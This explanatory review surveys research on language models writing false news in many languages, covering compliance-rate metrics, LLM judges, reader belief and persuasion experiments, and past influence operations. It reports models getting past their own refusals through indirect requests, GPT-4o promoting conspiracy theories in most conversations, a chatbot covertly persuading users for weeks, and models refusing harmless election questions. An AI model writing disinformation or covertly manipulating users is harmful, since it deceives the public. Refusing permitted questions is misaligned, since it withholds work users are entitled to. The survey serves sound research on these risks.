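# Language models as generators of multilingual disinformation, and how well their refusals hold

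## What is measured when a model is asked to write false news?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that covers false content whatever the intent, including a rumour that a relative forwards in good faith. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce disinformation. They often ask for a false news article, which looks like a news report but has a false central claim. Developers now train their models to decline such requests, so researchers study both how good the articles are and how often a model writes one. Both are harder to establish outside English, where models have less text to learn from and fewer people are available to check the results.

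An experiment usually starts from a narrative, the false claim or story that the article should support, such as "Vaccines cause autism." Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) took the narratives in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* from professional fact-checkers, who had already established that each claim was false and that people were spreading it.

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole document *x* of *N* words is the product of these steps:

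*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁), with *n* = *N*

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Training on news makes sentences that resemble news more probable, and a false report can resemble news just as closely as a true one. The model also picks words partly by chance, so the same request can yield an article on one try and a refusal on the next. That is why Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, collected three replies to every request.

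A model trained only to continue text is hard to direct. Given a request for an article, it may continue the request instead of writing the article. Instruction tuning fixes this with further training on requests paired with good replies. Vykopal and colleagues tried models without instruction tuning and found them too erratic to use. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. A jailbreak is a request reworked so that the model does what it was trained to refuse.

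A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. The number of speakers is a poor guide, and researchers define the category differently. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of models that grade other models, uses an older classification based on the amount of labelled data. Its low-resource group includes Indonesian and Thai, which current models already support fairly well. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) classifies languages by the amount of text in a public web collection, placing Chinese and Hindi in the higher-resource group and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole in the lower. Both measures are proxies, because nobody outside the companies knows how much text in each language a given model was trained on.

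### How the question arose

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and named fake news among the misuses it feared. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, reports that the company's monitoring of public forums found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. It adds that state-backed groups are much harder to monitor.

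In the same year, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced GROVER, a model of GPT-2's size trained only on news. Given an outlet, a date and a headline, GROVER writes the body of the article, then invents an author, and can then replace the headline with a more fitting one. Paid online workers rated real news written by people above GROVER's imitation of it, but they rated GROVER's rewritten propaganda as more trustworthy than the human originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3). The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question about style, so they could rate an article highly without believing it.

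GPT-3 followed in 2020. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested it on six disinformation tasks, including rewording one theme in many short messages and expanding a headline into a story. GPT-3 did well at both, and better still when a skilled person wrote its instructions and edited its output, but few people had access to it at the time. From late 2022, chatbots largely removed the barriers of skill and access by letting anyone type a request in ordinary words. They also began to refuse some requests, so researchers could now measure refusals as well.

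### Writing, repeating and persuading

Most experiments on refusal test whether a model will write a falsehood when a user asks for one. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), a test set covering 22 languages, is limited to this case. It uses an existing definition of fake news as articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false" and excludes falsehoods that arise from a model's own errors.

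Some tests measure accidental errors by asking a chatbot about the news and checking whether its answer repeats a false claim. In these tests, the user wants the truth. The chatbot may fail because its training data ended too early or because its web search found a bad page, and training it to refuse harmful requests does not fix either problem. A model could decline every request for an article saying that a vaccine causes infertility and still tell a patient that the vaccine does.

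Measuring persuasion requires readers. In a CSET survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. Leite and colleagues state that they did not measure any effect on people, and Vykopal and colleagues state that they did not assess how convincing their texts were. The share of requested articles that a model writes does not show whether anyone was misled, even if it is nine out of ten. When that share is low, a determined user may still get an article by asking again.

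### Four replies and the compliance rate

Leite and colleagues sort replies to a request for false news into four kinds, and the scheme is a useful one:

- **Refusal:** the model declines to write the article.
- **Disclaimer:** the model writes the article but attaches a warning, for instance that the content may be false.
- **Clean article:** the model writes a fluent article with no warning.
- **Malformed output:** the reply is nonsensical, cut off or in the wrong language.

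They call a clean article a "jailbreak" even when nobody reworked the request to get around a safeguard. This often causes confusion when comparing papers.

The compliance rate is the share of requests for false news that a model fulfils. It is also called the attack success rate, jailbreak rate or misinformation generation rate. It depends on whether researchers count an article with a disclaimer as fulfilling the request and whether they keep malformed outputs in the total.

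A hypothetical model receives 100 requests and returns 12 refusals, 20 disclaimers, 60 clean articles and 8 malformed outputs. Its compliance rate is 80% if disclaimers count as compliance and 60% if they do not. Excluding the malformed outputs as well reduces the total to 92, so the same 60 articles make 65%. The table shows these figures beside real ones from 424 replies that people labelled by hand for Leite and colleagues: 51 refusals, 24 disclaimers, 270 clean articles and 79 malformed outputs.

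| Counts as compliance | Total | Invented model | Leite and colleagues' sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean articles and disclaimers | All replies | 80% | 69% |
| Clean articles only | All replies | 60% | 64% |
| Clean articles only | Well-formed replies | 65% | 78% |
| Clean articles and disclaimers | Well-formed replies | 87% | 85% |

All the rows are valid, but they suit different questions. The first seems the best guide to what a propagandist could use, because a warning at the end of an article is easy to delete and a malformed article is useless. Someone who wants to know whether refusal training has had any effect would rather count articles with disclaimers separately from those without, and might well exclude malformed replies.

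Whether malformed outputs count in the total can change which model looks safer. Leite and colleagues asked eight models, the newest available at the end of 2024, for false articles tailored to readers of a given country, generation and political leaning. In one of their tables, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small, freely downloadable model, has a rate of 93.8%, above the 87.7% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their breakdown of the four kinds of reply reverses the order, with Qwen at 70.4% and GPT-4o at 86.2%. The paper does not explain the difference, but the breakdown also lists 24.9% of Qwen's outputs as malformed, and 70.4 divided by the remaining 75.1 is 93.7%. The table therefore seems to exclude malformed outputs from the total, while the breakdown includes them.

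### When weak language looks like safety

Now suppose the invented model gets the same 100 requests in a language it handles badly, and returns 5 refusals, 10 disclaimers, 40 clean articles and 45 malformed outputs. Counting disclaimers as compliance, the compliance rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though the model refused less than half as often, because so many of its outputs were malformed. A reader who sees only the compliance rate will wrongly conclude that the model is more careful in this language.

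*The Language Barrier* (2024), an early comparison of languages, reported that when harmful requests were made in lower-resource languages, more of the replies were harmful and fewer followed the request at all. Weaker refusals raise the compliance rate and irrelevant replies lower it, so a single rate shows only the net result.

The most detailed evidence comes from Nawal and colleagues, who gave ten models 296 harmful requests of many kinds, each with a web page the model could fetch. In the four smallest models, the share of harmful answers after fetching the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. This drop doesn't indicate better refusal, because the estimated share of refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. When asked separately to explain in English what a request was seeking, the same models succeeded for 99.2%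 of the English requests and for between 10.0% and 48.4% in the lower-resource languages.

Some replies in that study fit none of the four kinds neatly. A model may say it cannot work in the language, which looks like a refusal but has nothing to do with harm. Nawal and colleagues required the small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili. Of the answers that looked harmless, only 17.9% were genuine refusals, while 79.2% were either excuses about language or unusable text. For the six larger models, genuine refusals made up at least 70% of such answers in every language tested, so the problem mainly affects models that are weak in the language. A model sorted the answers, and no person checked its labels.

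Studies differ in how well they guard against the mistake. Kaneko and colleagues report broken outputs separately, as the "infelicity rate". Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, gave their raters just two labels, complied or refused, with none for a reply that was neither. They found that GPT-4o had an unusually low compliance rate in Igbo, and suggest that it may have been refusing because its Igbo was poor.

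### How replies get their labels

In the simplest method, people who know the language read each reply and label it according to written guidelines. Leite and colleagues had two people, at least one of them a native speaker, independently label every reply in their sample, and had a third settle disagreements. How often the first two agree shows how clear the categories are. If they agree almost perfectly, another pair of raters would probably produce much the same compliance rate.

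Raw agreement flatters, though. If 90% of replies are clean articles, two raters who hand out labels at random in that proportion will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the agreement the raters reached and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, two raters who agree on 90% of replies get a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. For the four reply types, Leite and colleagues found a kappa of 0.77 and raw agreement of 92% in English, but a kappa of 0.54 and raw agreement of 69% in Hindi. Rating replies is easier with only two labels, and Khan and colleagues report raw agreement of 97% on a first batch of 100 replies.

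People cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers use an LLM judge to label most of them. The judge is a language model that is given the request, the reply and a list of labels, and picks one label. Researchers check its choices against human labels on a sample. Khan and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 90% for both judges they tried, and used one of them on 669,280 replies. GPT-4, an earlier judge, did worse. Vykopal and colleagues measured agreement as a kappa of 0.82 between people, but only 0.45 between people and GPT-4. GPT-4 overcounted disclaimers, finding 52 for one model where the human raters had found 11.

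A judge's error rate of one in ten does limited damage to a comparison between languages if the errors are spread evenly across them, but there is reason to doubt that they are. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages, and the best model reached a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions. Judges are also checked least in the languages where checks would help most. Of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight made no check, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages.

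Leite and colleagues used fixed rules to pick out malformed outputs and a judge to label the rest. They checked the judge in each language using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The judge scored 0.92 in English, 0.85 in Hindi and Russian, and 0.78 in Portuguese, so a gap of a few points between the English and Portuguese compliance rates could come from the judge rather than the models.

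## How convincing are the false news articles that models write?

"Convincing" can mean that an article reads like competent news writing (fluent), that readers take its claim to be true (believed), or that people who read it agree with the claim more than people who did not (persuasive). Many experiments instead measure whether readers can tell that a machine wrote the text, which does not directly show whether they believe it. Nearly all the evidence concerns text that models wrote in English, usually their strongest language, so the English results serve as the baseline for other languages.

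### Fluent and on message

In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues examined the writing in false news articles generated by ten language models. The models and results are long out of date, but the study shows in detail what makes a false article better or worse.

The study used 20 narratives: four each on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, health and US elections, and four regional ones about Nigeria, France, the European Union and Britain. Each model received six requests per narrative. Three gave only the narrative's title, and three added an abstract, a paragraph of context based on fact-checkers' articles. This produced 120 texts per model and 1,200 in all.

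Members of the research team then rated 840 of the texts, from seven of the models, with two people reading each one. They answered six questions on a five-point scale: whether the text was coherent, whether it looked like a news article, whether it agreed with the narrative, whether it refuted it, and how far it added plausible new arguments for and against the narrative. The raters' scores were close on whether the text agreed with the narrative (a correlation of 0.85) and less close on coherence (0.57), mainly because the weakest models wrote text that was hard to classify. GPT-4 alone rated the texts from the other three models, and it tended to give higher scores than people did. The human raters were all European men who knew the subject, so their scores measure the quality of the articles and not their effect on an ordinary reader.

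Three of the models were versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so comparing them was a fairly clean test of the effect of size. With each increase in size, the text was more coherent, resembled news more closely, and offered more new arguments for the false claim. The tendency to contradict the claim stayed close to zero in all three.

Supplying an abstract made the articles support the narrative more and refute it less. It also reduced the number of new arguments, probably because the models repeated those in the abstract. Some models had no information about the war in Ukraine and wrote implausible articles about it from a title alone, but the abstract provided the missing information. A model's lack of information about recent events is therefore weak protection against a user who can supply a paragraph of background.

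The models also invented supporting evidence, including names, events and statistics. Fact-checkers may then have to trace a dozen details that appear nowhere else.

The models disagreed most with notorious health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism or that aircraft spray "chemtrails". They more readily accepted the claim that ivermectin cures COVID-19, and they tended to go along with the regional narratives. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little text about the regional claims to refute them. If so, models would push back less on a regional rumour than on a famous hoax. Four narratives are thin evidence for this, though, and they differ in more than geography. For example, the claim that Nigerian voters could print their own voting cards resembles a routine administrative notice.

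Outright refusals were rare. Falcon, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and alter), refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 articles. ChatGPT refused 3 and added 12 disclaimers. The human raters found no refusals or disclaimers from the other five models. In an earlier run in March 2023, ChatGPT had given 25 refusals or disclaimers, rather than 15, so its behaviour had changed within months.

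These counts don't include cases where a model accepts the request but writes an article against the narrative. Falcon's texts generally disagreed with the claims they were supposed to support, so the 74 without a refusal or disclaimer were not all usable as disinformation. For Llama-2, Meta's model of that year, GPT-4 counted 42 refusals and 24 disclaimers, but these figures are rough at best because GPT-4's labels often differed from people's.

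### Passing for human work

An influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to sway opinion, needs articles, accounts to post them and other accounts to agree. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on all of these in a British setting. Its test set, DisElect, has 2,200 requests. Half concern false information about voting, such as a changed election date in a particular town, and half concern claims about 50 named Members of Parliament (MPs). The requests cover four stages: the opening of a news article, the profile of a fake account, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post. The article opening is only two sentences long, so the study tests short texts.

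Of 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, only Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of requests about either MPs or voting. Across all models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about MPs and 6.8% for voting. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of the incoherent or evasive replies. Weak models can therefore appear safe, which also complicates comparisons between languages.

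All three models also refused more often when asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They refused more often for women than for men, more often for Labour MPs than for others, and most often for female Labour MPs. Llama 2 and Gemma even declined some of the 50 harmless election questions that Williams and colleagues included for comparison.

Many requests in DisElect look innocent on their own, so a model that fulfills one does not necessarily show a failure of refusal training. For example, some requests ask for the profile of a left-wing resident of some town, and one of the four claims about MPs is only that they approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse every request. They think providers have a better chance of catching such operations by looking for patterns across many requests.

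In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell the models' texts from human ones. At each stage, a participant saw 15 texts from one model and 15 by people, in random order, and labelled each as human or AI. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the model's texts as human. They labelled 62% of Llama 3's texts and 59% of Gemini's as human, in both cases a higher share than for the human-written texts shown alongside them.

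A model could score higher than the human writers because participants probably expected a roughly even split between human and AI texts. Each AI text they took for human would then have made them likelier to label a human text as AI. The human texts came from another research team, and working propagandists might have done better or worse. The models also did less well with local detail. In the experiment on a changed voting date, whose participants all lived in London, the models averaged 44%, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments on MPs. Neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers in the London experiment.

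The price difference is harder to dispute. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial writing service and about $0.30 from Gemini.

None of this measures belief, because a reader can correctly identify a text as machine-written and still accept its claims, or mistake it for human work and think the writer is lying. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) separated the two judgements by having readers rate texts on one scale from machine to human and another from fake to legitimate. It reports that readers could not tell the output of six models, the newest of them GPT-4o, from human text. Separating the judgements is a good idea, but the result deserves little weight because about 98% of the texts came from machines, which leaves few human texts for comparison. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants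 who each rated at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 judgements, but it reports 2,318.

### Whether readers believe the articles

In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a competition at Pennsylvania State University to test whether people believe false news written with chatbots. The 110 entrants used chatbots to write 252 false stories, with cash prizes for the most persuasive and effective. Another 84 people then each tried to tell nine of these stories from nine real ones without using the internet. They identified about 60% of the false stories, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

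Even that modest figure may overstate how well the judges could spot false stories. They knew that some of the stories were false, and they also labelled many real ones as false, so some of their success came from general suspicion. The organisers had deliberately picked unusual real stories, which made the task harder than reading an ordinary newspaper. Someone scrolling through a news feed hasn't been warned to expect false stories, so they would probably catch fewer of them, but they would also doubt fewer true reports.

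Stories that the entrants had revised by hand fooled the judges most often. The judges identified only 38% of these, compared with 60% or more for nearly every other way of producing a story. The evidence is weak because there were only 13 such stories, of which the judges identified 5. But the result is what one would expect, because a person can remove the odd name or impossible location that gives a machine's draft away.

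Local knowledge gave the judges no clear advantage. They identified 67% of the false stories about their own region, compared with 58% to 72% for other topics. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested this question directly with English-language news about South Africa. They had GPT-4o write a false version of each of ten true articles, keeping the subject and style but inserting fabricated claims. GPT-4o refused direct requests for fake news but complied with an indirect one. 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities then rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

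South Africans did better than the others on the true articles and worse on the false ones. The paper expresses this as distance from the ideal rating, which hides what happened. Converted back into average ratings, the results are as follows:

| Readers | True articles | False articles by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the false articles slightly more credible than the true ones. South Africans gave both kinds higher ratings than the other group did, which made their ratings more accurate for true articles and less accurate for false ones. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute the pattern to greater trust in the news. Familiarity with the country seems to have affected people's trust in the articles more than their ability to tell true from false.

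The reasons that participants gave suggest the same conclusion. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic equally often for correct and incorrect judgements (15.5% each). The other readers relied on writing quality, which they cited more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were right (22.1%). Writing quality is a poor cue when a model keeps the style of a real article. The study had 89 mostly young participants and ten pairs of articles, too few to establish how much familiarity helps. It also tested only English, one of South Africa's twelve official languages.

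A far larger experiment had less worrying results. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in the spring of 2025. Each respondent saw eight short illustrated news items about the war in Ukraine: two true and two false items made by humans, and two true and two false items made by AI. Respondents did not know whether a human or AI had made an item. They rated how real it seemed on a four-point scale and how likely they were to share it.

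Respondents distinguished true items from false ones, but not sharply. They rated 57% of the true items and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real. Whether a person or GPT-4o had made an item mattered very little. Respondents rated 47% of the AI items and 44% of the human ones as real, and were willing to share 31% of the AI items and 29% of the human ones. Older, better-educated and more reflective respondents separated true from false more clearly, but whether an item was made by AI or a person made little difference in any group.

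The survey's design limits what it shows about GPT-4o's writing. GPT-4o elaborated on existing false headlines, so it did not have to invent plausible falsehoods. It also wrote only in English, and local experts translated the items for each country. The survey therefore shows how Europeans respond to competent translations, but not how well GPT-4o would have written in Hungarian or Latvian.

Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether AI or human falsehoods are more believable. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which 697 people recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for human-written tweets). Stefkovics and Gere cite an American experiment in which readers found AI-generated fake news about COVID-19 less accurate than fake news written by humans. The differences are small, and the choice of stories could easily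 account for them.

A more recent evaluation, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), found that 2,000 AI-generated false claims scored lower on believability than real claims collected from fact-checkers. However, the raters were personas simulated by a language model, and their ratings cannot replace those of human readers, especially when the question is what people find believable.

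### Whether an article changes minds

To measure how persuasive an article is, researchers need a comparison with people who did not read it. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) included this comparison and also tested real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and reduced each to its main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans stated how much they agreed with the claims, some after reading an article on the topic and some without reading one.

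| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three per topic, from better instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement with the intended claims by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real propaganda. When people either removed two articles that failed to make the intended claim or gave GPT-3 cleaner English to work from, there was no statistically significant difference between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda.

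The last row is less reliable than the others. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of three articles on each topic after seeing how respondents reacted, so some of its lead over the other two is due to luck. A propagandist would have to choose an article without those results or pay for a survey first.

The originals were also an undemanding benchmark, since they contained typing and grammar errors and only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy. Some of the claims are more debatable than false, and respondents gave their opinion right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted. Still, it is good evidence that a model from 2020 could already do this work about as well as the people states employed for it.

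*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with articles from a real operation. DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, switched in September 2023 from copying other sites' stories to rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. With ten articles per period, the study could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness, but automating the writing does not seem to have made it much worse.

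Telling readers that an AI wrote a text may do little to reduce its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read the same message about a policy, attributed to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. The AI label did not reduce the message's effect on their support for the policy. Stefkovics and Gere cite other experiments in which an AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. These findings are compatible, because a label can lower a reader's opinion of a text without cancelling its influence. However, the first experiment used messages arguing for policies, so its result may not apply to false news.

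Chatbots can also persuade through conversation, where they can answer a person's doubts in a way an article cannot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. In the first of four studies, which used a GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so debunking had no clear advantage on average, although very large shifts were more often toward disbelief.

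The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. Requiring it to use only accurate arguments cut the effect to 4.6 points, and the share of its claims that another AI system rated false fell from about 23% to 6%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. After a second conversation in which the chatbot rebutted its own false claims, participants in the first two studies believed the theory less than they had at the start, but people who read a false article on a website don't get that follow-up.

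In all these experiments, participants read or talked because a survey asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much that matters. They built a chatbot on the recent models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some voters' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other voters used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

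The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Part of the reason for the difference is that 40% of the people in the hidden condition never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers changed the site to encourage economic topics. But if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, so a passing remark must also persuade far less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

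Velez and colleagues studied policy arguments, not false news, but their result is a reason to be careful with the large effects in the propaganda experiments. Goldstein's respondents were given an article to read, on topics many probably knew little about. On the open web, people may never come across a false article, or may see only its headline. The 19-point rise is therefore better evidence of how GPT-3's articles could affect someone who read them through than of how they would affect a population. There is no comparable figure for newer models, and the most recent model whose false news articles people read in any of these experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024.

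## Can people produce convincing false news in a language they do not speak?

Before chatbots, an influence operation aimed at another country needed people who could write in its language. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes that in-house staff help keep an operation secret but may lack the linguistic and cultural knowledge that effective disinformation requires. Models have removed much of this barrier for languages with a lot of text online, but far less of it for languages with little. Someone who cannot read the language still has trouble judging how good the text is.

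### Errors that gave operations away

The best-documented case from before chatbots is Secondary Infektion, an operation run from Russia that posted at least 2,500 items in seven languages between 2014 and early 2020. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), a report from the network-analysis company Graphika, lists errors typical of native Russian speakers. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", and the operation misused them in phrases such as "first the Europe, then the world". It also got the word order of questions wrong ("Why the truth is concealed?") and misplaced possessives ("3.15 million Germany's new citizens").

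The same kinds of error appear in other Russian operations, so they helped investigators connect one post to another. But many honest Russian speakers make these errors in English, and Nimmo and colleagues call the errors "wholly insufficient for attribution alone". They used the errors to corroborate the technical evidence that had led Facebook to trace the operation to Russia in 2019. *Intent to Infekt*, by the security company Recorded Future, likewise lists Russian speakers' errors as one of several features that the campaign Operation Pinball shared with Secondary Infektion.

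In 2021, an account on the Swedish forum Flashback promoted a screenshot of a supposed parliamentary motion. Recorded Future (2021) judged this to be very probably the work of Secondary Infektion. The post's Swedish was so poor that a local political observer was unlikely to have written it, and the analysts suspected machine translation.

Ordinary readers noticed too, and commenters ridiculed Secondary Infektion's stories or called the writers Russian trolls. Almost none of the posts attracted measurable attention, but bad grammar was not the only reason. Perfect English might have reduced the ridicule without attracting many readers, because the operators typically opened an account, posted once and abandoned it within an hour, so they never built an audience.

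Besides grammatical mistakes, stray characters and hidden formatting can also reveal that a writer normally works in another language. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) describes an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and its partner Erebus into a Polish-language news site launched in August 2020. In one article, the writer typed the Polish letter "ó" correctly 21 times but typed the Cyrillic letter for the same sound three times. Hidden formatting in four articles marked Russian as the document's main language and Polish as the exception. The site also had images with Russian file names and a contributor whose photograph came from a Russian social network. DFRLab concluded that the site was probably a foreign operation, possibly a Belarusian one.

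A language model would have prevented the keyboard slips, because it doesn't switch between keyboards. It would not have removed the Russian file names or the stolen photograph, and its text would still have picked up the Russian formatting if someone had pasted it through the same word processor. Fluent writing therefore removes a clue visible to readers, but investigators still have several others.

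### How well models write in different languages

In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues tested only English. They expected that false articles in other languages might be less convincing, because models usually write worse in those languages. The difference in quality now depends heavily on the language.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested language models on one part of grammar in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average score for the largest model in each of six open-weight families, after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It groups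 languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

| Text in Common Crawl | Number of languages | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish | 94.5% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Nheengatu, Gothic | 62.5% |

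The assistant training itself makes the models somewhat less accurate. Before it, the same models averaged 97.9% in the top group and 65.3% in the bottom one. Models went from right to wrong answers more often in the bottom group, even on sentences where their initial confidence was the same.

These percentages are not error rates for finished articles. After its assistant training, Google's Gemma 4 preferred "Many details remains to be worked out" to the correct version, a mistake it would be unlikely to make in its own English prose. The test covers only agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs, and does not measure idiom or tone. The bottom group also includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, which are irrelevant to disinformation, and results within the group vary widely. Chen and Jumelet tested no closed commercial models. Still, the drop from 94.5% to 62.5% is far too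 large for these limitations alone to explain.

Models that reason well in English can write badly in Marathi or Swahili. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model first works out what to say, largely without regard to the language of the answer, and then translates it into that language. For smaller languages, the paper suggests that the failure often occurs in translation.

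They tested this on single words. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and only the last layer normally produces text. A technique called the logit lens turns the state of an earlier layer into words, as though the model had stopped there. When the task is to translate the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, an earlier layer may yield "cat" in English or French even though the final answer is wrong. Bafna and colleagues count this as a translation failure. Their measure is:

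share of failures due to translation = (words correct at an earlier layer − words correct at the end) / words wrong at the end

If a model has the right concept for 80 words out of 100 at some earlier layer but gives only 40 correct answers, translation accounts for 40 of its 60 failures, or 67%.

The experiment used 400 words, three source languages and 36 target languages, for 108 pairs in total. For Llama 3.1, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, translation caused more than half the failures in 78% of the pairs. For Aya 23, a model of the same size built to be multilingual, it did so in 65% of the pairs. The highest share was 91% of failures, for Llama going from Spanish to Marathi.

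The input language affected whether Aya identified a word's meaning at all. It represented the right concept at some layer for 85% of the Spanish words but only 25% of the Telugu ones. A propagandist who gives instructions in English or Russian avoids this problem and faces only the model's difficulty in producing the target language.

The method probably exaggerates the role of translation, because an earlier layer is counted as correct for the right concept in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer must match a listed word in one. Translating a word is also much simpler than writing an article, and Bafna and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds for every task. If it does hold for articles, a model may only need to translate better, not reason better, to write better in small languages. A trial of a much larger Llama on four language pairs is consistent with this. The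 larger model found the right concept about as often as the small one, but more often put it into the right language.

### False posts in Central Europe

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tests a task closer to what an influence operation would want. The study prompted 16 open-weight models to write social media posts about six false narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories. Half the requests were for posts supporting the narrative and half for posts opposing it. Some posts had to appeal to a particular audience, such as European conservatives, and all had to suit a particular platform. The models produced 17,280 texts in English, Estonian, Ukrainian and seven Central European languages.

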